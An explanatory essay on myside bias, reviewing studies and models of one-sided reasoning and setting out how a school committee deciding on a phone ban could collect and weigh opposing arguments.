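Studies have repeatedly failed to find that people who score higher on actively open-minded thinking show less myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side. Psychologists measure this kind of thinking with questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people should take account of evidence against their opinions. The finding is surprising because avoiding myside bias is central to the idea of open-mindedness. Scores do correlate with other measures of good reasoning: Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on their questionnaire correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking.

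They think this is because myside bias depends on convictions, which are beliefs that people are emotionally committed to. They imagine a visitor to a planet just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. The visitor would easily accept the brown roses, but would probably want to argue if the inhabitants said that left-handed people were morally inferior. The questionnaires don't specify which opinion is at stake, so people may answer while thinking of one they could easily give up, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter.

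Stanovich and Toplak also distinguish between beliefs that evidence can settle and beliefs that depend partly on values. For example, how much a country spends on health care is a factual question, but the answer to whether that is too much also depends on values. Dana's opinion probably combines both kinds. She might readily change her mind about whether phones lower marks, but not about whether children should spend more of their day away from screens.

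People who are very biased on one issue are not especially likely to be biased on another, but some issues reliably produce more bias than others. A class that writes balanced lists of arguments about school uniforms, for example, may write very one-sided ones about abortion. Stanovich and Toplak therefore suggest that researchers focus more on differences between beliefs and less on differences between people.

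*Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) reports three studies in which people who scored high on intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking and the enjoyment of hard thinking had a stronger myside bias, but judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that the bias can come from careful earlier thought based on a person's values.

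This is the best evidence that people can be one-sided because they have already weighed the arguments. But someone who judges one side's arguments accurately may still judge the other side's unfairly. Dana might be excellent at telling good arguments for the ban from bad ones and still underrate every objection to it.

Other evidence on earlier thought is less favourable to this explanation. The 20 students Perkins interviewed said they had previously thought about their question for 30 minutes on average. Those who had thought longer were not noticeably more confident, did not give more arguments and were no less willing to change their minds. However, half an hour may be too little to count as careful weighing. The evidence from the choice-blindness experiments is mixed. In the park, politically active people were better at noticing altered answers about current issues than about abstract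 principles, but in the election experiment, people who described themselves as politically engaged corrected no more answers than anyone else.

### Separating the remaining explanations

Self-serving argument, belief conservatism and earlier weighing are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. Dana, for example, has thought about the ban, already supports it and expects to argue about it with other parents. Schwardmann and colleagues come closest to separating the three in their study of debaters, who became more confident in a side they had drawn at random. Earlier weighing can't explain that change. But the debaters had no time to hold the belief before they began to argue for it, so the results can't show whether conservatism also leads people to favour their own side.

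An experiment could separate the three by using an invented dispute, such as whether a fictional town should close its main street to cars. Everyone would read the same eight facts, four on each side and about equally strong. Half would see the facts in favour first, and the other half would start with the facts against. After the first four, participants would say which side they favoured. The researcher would then tell a randomly chosen half that they would defend their view against an opponent, and the rest that they would write a neutral briefing for the mayor. Finally, everyone would read the other four facts, list reasons on both sides and rate their opinion again.

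| Explanation | Effect of seeing one side first | Effect of expecting to defend a view |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weighing | None, because everyone ends up with the same evidence | None |
| Belief conservatism | Lists and opinions favour the side people saw first | None |
| Self-serving argument | Lists favour the side people saw first, mainly if they expect to defend it | More one-sided lists |

All eight facts should stay on the screen so that people don't favour the first side just because they remember it better. Another group should read the facts without stating an opinion halfway through. If this group also favours the side it saw first, the cause might be the reading order rather than loyalty to a stated opinion.

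Researchers can't use an invented dispute to learn how people treat their convictions. They could instead ask people, a week beforehand, to write down every objection they had already considered and why they had rejected it. If Dana had written that pupils would message each other on their laptops, and explained why this didn't worry her, she would have had a reason to leave it off her later list. If she first thought of this objection when an interviewer pressed her, she could not have weighed it before.

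## Using the exercise in public deliberation

Suppose Dana's school asks a committee of ten parents whether it should ban phones. A member doesn't have to think of every objection herself, because others may raise the ones she misses. So whether the school should ask the parents to argue against their own views depends partly on who is on the committee.

### Even and lopsided groups

Perkins's interviews give a rough idea of the difference the exercise could make. His students first gave an average of 3.45 arguments for their own side and 0.73 for the other. After step-by-step prompts, they had given about 7.3 and 5.6. If eight of the ten parents support the ban and they write as much as Perkins's students did before the prompts, their lists will contain:

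arguments for the ban: 8 × 3.45 + 2 × 0.73 = 29.1

arguments against it: 8 × 0.73 + 2 × 3.45 = 12.7

About 70% of the arguments therefore favour the ban. The table compares this committee with an evenly split one and a unanimous one.

| Supporters and opponents | For and against, before prompts | For and against, after prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 8 and 2 | 70% and 30% | 54% and 46% |
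| 10 and 0 | 83% and 17% | 57% and 43% |

If p is the proportion of members who support the ban and r is the myside ratio on both sides, then:

proportion of arguments for the ban = 0.5 + 2 × (p − 0.5) × (r − 0.5)

When p is 0.5, the second part is zero, so an evenly split committee collects a balanced set of arguments no matter how one-sided its members are. Such a committee doesn't need the exercise for balance, though it may still want to use it to make parents question their own opinions. The exercise helps more when the committee is more unevenly split.

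The exercise also makes the committee less dependent on the two opponents of the ban. Without prompts, they supply 6.9 of the 12.7 arguments against it. If they are too shy to speak, the proportion of arguments for the ban rises from 70% to 83%. With prompts, it rises only from 54% to 57%, because the supporters have already written most of the objections.

These totals count repeated arguments, so if eight parents write that phones distract pupils, that one idea is counted eight times. Suppose there were ten different arguments on each side, and each parent's list were a random selection from them. Even without prompts, the committee of eight and two would find nearly all ten arguments for the ban and between seven and eight of those against it. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much of the opposing case the committee would miss. They also come from only 20 students, so they are only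 a rough guide to what parents would write.

### The case for letting people be one-sided

Hugo Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in 2012 that biased individuals can reason well together as long as they disagree. This follows from the theory that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments. Dana searches hard for reasons to ban phones, her opponents search just as hard for reasons to allow them, and each side finds flaws the other has overlooked. In a group where everybody agrees, nobody does this checking, and members can talk each other into more extreme views.

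If they are right, asking everybody to argue against their own position could waste the committee's time. The ban's opponents probably know the best objections already, and will defend them with more energy than Dana would. But the argument holds only if the group contains enough disagreement and its members judge each other's arguments reasonably fairly. Researchers have used computer models to explore what happens when one of these conditions fails.

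### A simulated debate between ten people

Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates*, simulated ten scientists choosing between two theories. The scientists were biased when they looked for arguments but fair when they judged them. The model works as follows:

1. Each side starts with five main arguments, which everyone knows. All five have the same strength, between 0 and 1.
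2. Each scientist picks an argument at random and looks for a counterargument. Without bias, the chance of finding one is 1 minus the argument's strength. Bias lowers this chance by 0.3 if the argument supports the scientist's own side, and raises it by 0.3 if it supports the other side.
3. Everyone else who knows the original argument has a 50% chance of taking in the counterargument. Others can attack the counterargument later.
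4. Each scientist counts how many main arguments on each side have survived the objections they know about, and prefers the side with more. If the sides are equal, the scientist's preference stays the same.

The scientists repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times. Without bias, most of them end up preferring the stronger theory on average, whichever they preferred at the start. Biased groups do just as well if they start out evenly split. But if nine of the ten start on one side, that side still has more support at the end on average, even when the other theory is stronger by 0.2.

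The phone ban shows why. Suppose the arguments on both sides have a strength of 0.5, and eight of the ten people support the ban. A supporter who examines an argument for the ban has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and an opponent has an 80% chance. The average chances across the group are:

flaw in an argument for the ban: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

flaw in an argument against it: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

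The group is about twice as likely to find a flaw in the case against the ban as in the case for it, although both cases are equally good. According to the formula Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues fitted to their results, on average more than nine of the ten people would end up supporting the ban. With a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.3, between seven and eight would. The researchers did not simulate the exercise of arguing against oneself, but their model implies that it would help a lopsided group if it reduces this bias.

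They also tested a shared standard that filters out weak arguments before others hear them. This helped only a little, and hardly at all when the two sides were about equally strong.

Surprisingly, the biased groups ended up less polarised, meaning that the minority camp was smaller relative to the majority. Once everyone in a biased group agrees, its members rarely find an argument that makes anyone reconsider. A committee that agrees quickly may therefore just have stopped looking for objections.

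### Unfair judges and like-minded company

People often judge arguments unfairly. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) bases a model on an experiment in which 1,078 people in Germany each read seven arguments for and seven against a way of generating electricity, such as coal or wind power. Participants found arguments for their own side more persuasive, especially if their views were strong.

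In the model, there are four arguments on each side. A person's attitude, o, is the number of arguments she accepts in favour minus the number she accepts against. The strength of her bias is β, and when she hears a new argument, her chance of accepting it is:

argument in favour: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × o))

argument against: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × o))

Suppose Dana's attitude to the ban is +2 and she hears all eight arguments.

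| Strength of bias (β) | Chance of accepting a new argument for the ban | Chance of accepting a new argument against it | Expected change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 31% | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 17% | +0.33 |

The same balanced set of arguments makes a person more moderate if their bias is weak and more extreme if it is strong. The turning point is a bias strength (β) of about 0.5. Banisch and Shamon estimate that people's bias was below this level for gas and biomass, but above it for coal, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind. When they simulated groups, weak bias helped members agree sooner, while strong bias produced two opposed camps that could last a very long time.

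The participants had volunteered for an online panel, so the exact estimates may not apply to other people. But the model shows why the committee has to get its members to take opposing arguments seriously, as well as collecting a balanced set.

Who talks to whom also matters. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) used a model and an experiment with 96 people to show that a group can split into opposing camps just because people mostly exchange arguments with those who already agree with them, even if nobody dislikes the other camp or wants to differ from it. Even an evenly split committee could lose its advantage if the supporters all sit at one table and the opponents at another.

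### A weekend in Dallas

Opponents can move closer through deliberation without being asked to argue against their own positions. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They had briefing materials with the best arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires and didn't have to vote in front of each other. Another 844 people answered the same questions without taking part in the event.

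Democrats and Republicans were deeply divided over 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend, their average positions had moved closer together on 22 of them. Some of the largest changes were among Republicans and others among Democrats.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live and work in the US legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
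| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Democrats also rated Republicans 13 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than before, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points warmer. Opinions and feelings in the comparison group hardly changed, so answering the questions twice can't explain these results.

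These are large changes, but participants read, talked, listened to experts and spent a weekend together, so it is hard to say what caused them. They also answered the final questionnaire just before they left, when they probably felt warmest towards the people they had met. The event shows that depolarisation is possible without the exercise, but not whether the exercise would have helped.

Deliberation doesn't always reduce polarisation, either. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, of which about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and half reported less. The paper also analyses two online events about the metaverse and generative AI, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. Disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. But on more than 90% of the questions, deliberation changed participants' ranking by level of support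 more than answering the survey twice did. This suggests that people were reconsidering their own positions instead of all drifting in the same direction.

In a third event, with 116 small groups, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said with how their group's opinions changed. Groups tended to move towards positions their members had spoken up for, and this link was stronger when the speakers gave reasons. Saying something new made no comparable difference. The event had no control group, and speakers may have been expressing a change that was already under way. Still, the result is a reason for the school to ask parents for a few well-explained objections rather than a long list of new ones.

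### Replying, combining or just commenting

Two large survey experiments tested what people do with opposing arguments when they are asked to respond in different ways. In March 2021, 2,132 people in Germany considered whether protecting health or protecting freedom should come first during the Covid-19 pandemic. Later that year, 2,134 people in Austria considered compulsory vaccination, which was dividing the country at the time. Researchers showed most participants arguments for both sides and then randomly assigned some of them to one of three writing tasks:

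- reply to a challenge to their own position
- look for a way to combine the two positions
- say something about the two positions

Others read the arguments without writing anything, and a control group read only a general text about the pandemic.

In both countries, people who replied to a challenge or simply commented justified their views more thoroughly than those who tried to combine the positions. Those who tried to combine the positions made constructive proposals more often. In Germany, about half did, compared with 11% of those who commented and 5% of those who replied to a challenge.

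In Germany, all three tasks made people more likely to moderate their views than the control text did, but so did just reading the arguments. In Austria, only commenting had this effect, while replying to a challenge and looking for a combination made people more likely to become more extreme. People also used more negative words in these two tasks, so even a request to find common ground may come across as an attack when emotions are strong.

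About 84% of the Austrians gave the same answer before and after, possibly in part because the second questionnaire reminded them of their first answer. None of the tasks made opponents of compulsory vaccination more moderate.

Participants in these experiments did not have to argue against their own view, and each wrote one short comment without getting a reply. The open invitation to comment on both positions comes closest to the exercise. For a heated issue, it may be safer to start with a gentle request like this than with a demand for compromise.

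### Chatting before a vote

In *Using Arguments to Persuade*, Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang (2022) put 1,126 people into online chats of usually five people just before California voted on rent control in November 2018. They asked participants beforehand how they intended to vote and, after the election, how they had voted. On average, people who had chatted were no more likely to have changed their minds than people who hadn't.

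This average combines two opposite tendencies. Of the people who had at least one chat partner on their own side, 13% changed their minds, compared with 20% of those who had none. These allies seemed to strengthen people's views even when they gave no arguments. The presence of opponents alone had no clear effect, but their arguments did. Of the people who faced at least one opposing argument, 17.8% changed their minds, compared with 8.9% of the rest.

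The arguments mainly persuaded people to vote against rent control. Its supporters gave fewer arguments, so its opponents heard fewer reasons to change their minds. The exercise might help in such a case by having opponents write the arguments that supporters hadn't made, but Hüning and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers assigned people to chats at random, which makes the finding about like-minded partners fairly reliable. They could not randomly assign how many arguments people gave, and chats with many arguments may have differed in other ways. About a third of those who chatted didn't answer the second survey. Even so, the results suggest that a committee shouldn't begin with a show of hands. If Dana sees seven other hands go up for the ban, she may become surer of it before anyone has given a reason.

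### Building lists from other people's points

ConsiderIt is a website that lets people see each other's arguments without having to talk. *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, by Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues, describes how residents of Washington State used it to think about nine ballot measures in 2010. Users mark their opinion on a slider and list pros and cons. Beside their list, they see four pros and four cons written by other people. They can copy any of these into their own list or write new ones for others to use. Afterwards, they can see which points were popular with supporters, opponents or people in between.

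If Dana used the website, she wouldn't have to invent every objection to the ban. She could take the point about diabetes from a parent who had to deal with it. If her column of cons were empty, she would also see that she had considered only one side. The site ranks points partly by whether people with different opinions include them, so an objection that some supporters include can rank above one that only opponents include.

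Kriplean and colleagues studied a website for weighing up ballot measures and found that users often included both pros and cons, as well as points by people who disagreed with them. The site attracted thousands of users in the five weeks before the election, though only hundreds contributed. Because the users had chosen to visit the site, they may have been unusually willing to consider both sides anyway, and there was no comparison group to check this against.

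A school could use a similar website to avoid collecting the same argument eight times. But it should collect private lists first, because once people see others' points, their lists no longer show what they would have come up with on their own. It might also leave out the opening slider, which asks people for their opinion. The designers realised that stating an opinion first could anchor people to it, but kept the slider because early testers enjoyed using it.

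### Hearing arguments from people who believe them

John Stuart Mill would have considered an invented objection a poor substitute for a real opponent. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that it isn't enough to learn opposing arguments from one's own teachers, and that a person must "be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them".

Iordanou and Kuhn (2020), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, tested this idea with 127 pupils, mostly aged 10 and 11, who were discussing whether their country should produce electricity from gas or solar energy. The pupils spent twelve sessions preparing for a class debate. In eight of them, they worked in pairs and exchanged messages with another pair. In some classes the other pair always disagreed with them, and in the rest it was always on their own side. By the end, everyone had seen the same 24 facts. Pupils who talked to their own side also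 had to anticipate what their opponents would say and plan a reply.

The table shows what proportion of pupils did each of these things at least once in their final essays.

| | Talked to opponents | Talked to their own side |
|---|---|---|
| Backed up a claim with relevant evidence | 94% | 62% |
| Criticised the other side's position | 62% | 63% |
| Admitted a weakness in their own position | 15% | 3% |

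Both groups were equally good at attacking the other side, but those who had talked to opponents were more likely to admit that their own side had weaknesses. They usually then answered the weakness they had admitted, so they hadn't necessarily become less sure of their position. Iordanou and Kuhn followed 44 of the pupils for a second year, when the pupils discussed genetically modified food. By the end, 53% of those who talked to opponents admitted a weakness in their own position, compared with 9% of the others.

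Meeting opponents also seems to have changed what the pupils wanted to know. The researchers recorded which facts six pairs from each group chose to look at. In the first four sessions, four of the six pairs facing opponents looked mainly at facts about the other side's energy source, while none of the pairs talking to their own side did.

These results support bringing opponents together, but they don't fully test Mill's claim, because pupils who only talked to their own side had nobody arguing against them. To find out whether sincerity matters, the researchers would have needed a third group whose partners argued for the other side without believing in it. They also assigned whole classes, only six in total, to one type of partner or the other, so some of the difference could be due to the classes themselves. Iordanou and Kuhn leave open whether adults would respond the same way when discussing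 beliefs they care deeply about.

### People who are not in the room

A committee shouldn't use invented opposition to replace people it has left out, whether or not sincerity makes an argument more persuasive. Parents can only write down objections they know about or can work out. Dana thought of pupils with diabetes, but she may not know that one pupil looks after a sick father and checks his messages between lessons. Brand and colleagues found that people could imitate their opponents quite well, but the debates they chose had been in the news for years. People whose views rarely get attention are probably harder to imitate.

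People who are absent also can't correct a mistake. If the committee concludes that pupils who care for a relative could use the office phone, only those pupils can say that they would be too embarrassed to ask. And even if the committee guessed all their reasons, the pupils would still have had no say in a rule they have to live with.

America in One Room had the same problem. The organisers recruited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part and nobody could speak from experience about living in the country illegally. Many participants did talk about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and opinions became more sympathetic to immigrants.

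The school should therefore invite the people a ban would affect before it asks parents to imagine those people's views. The exercise is more useful when the people affected are present but outnumbered, because others then help them make their case.

### A sequence for an organiser

The following sequence puts the steps in an order that the school could use.

| Step | What to do | Failure to watch for |
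|---|---|---|
| Private lists | Before anyone speaks, parents record their opinion, their most important reason and everything else that bears on the question. | Parents compare notes or guess what the school wants to hear. |
| Quota for the other side | Each parent adds two or three reasons against their own view and explains them. | Parents fill the quota with trivial points, or find it so hard that they become surer they were right. |
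| Check by real opponents | People who hold the opposing view read the reasons without names, mark any they don't recognise and add what is missing. | Two opponents end up doing all the work, or reject a good objection because it is unfamiliar. |
| Discussion | Mixed groups start with the strongest objections to the majority's view. Nobody votes until the end. | Supporters repeat their own case, and the minority stops talking. |
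| Delayed measurement | Parents answer the same questions about the ban and its opponents before the exercise, straight afterwards and a month later. | Those who disliked the evening don't reply, which makes it look more successful than it was. |

The school should collect the lists before deciding how to run the discussion. If the parents are evenly split and both sides have written good arguments, it could skip the quota and spend the time on discussion. If nine of the ten support the ban, it should use the quota and look for more opponents to invite.

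Researchers have tested parts of this sequence together, but not the whole of it.

| Steps | Where people have combined them | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Private list, then a quota | Perkins's interviews | Whether it improves a later group discussion |
| Arguments on both sides, then discussion | America in One Room and the online events | Whether people would gain more if they wrote objections first |
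| Lists that draw on other people's points | ConsiderIt | Whether the lists are more balanced than they would otherwise have been |
| Arguing for the other side, then delayed measurement | The experiment by Gamba and colleagues | Whether the results apply to groups, since students worked alone or in pairs |
| Quota, check by opponents, then discussion | None of these studies | Whether the steps work together at all |

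The most useful experiment would randomly assign half of the groups at a large event to write objections to their own views before the discussion, and have the other half spend the same time reading the briefing again. It would need many groups, because members influence each other and their answers are not independent. The number of people needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation between members of the same group

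With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample is 1.9 times as large. If researchers compare only people's final opinions, detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) takes about 390 people per condition when they work alone and about 750, or 75 groups, when they work in groups. One school couldn't provide that many participants, but an online event with thousands of people easily could.
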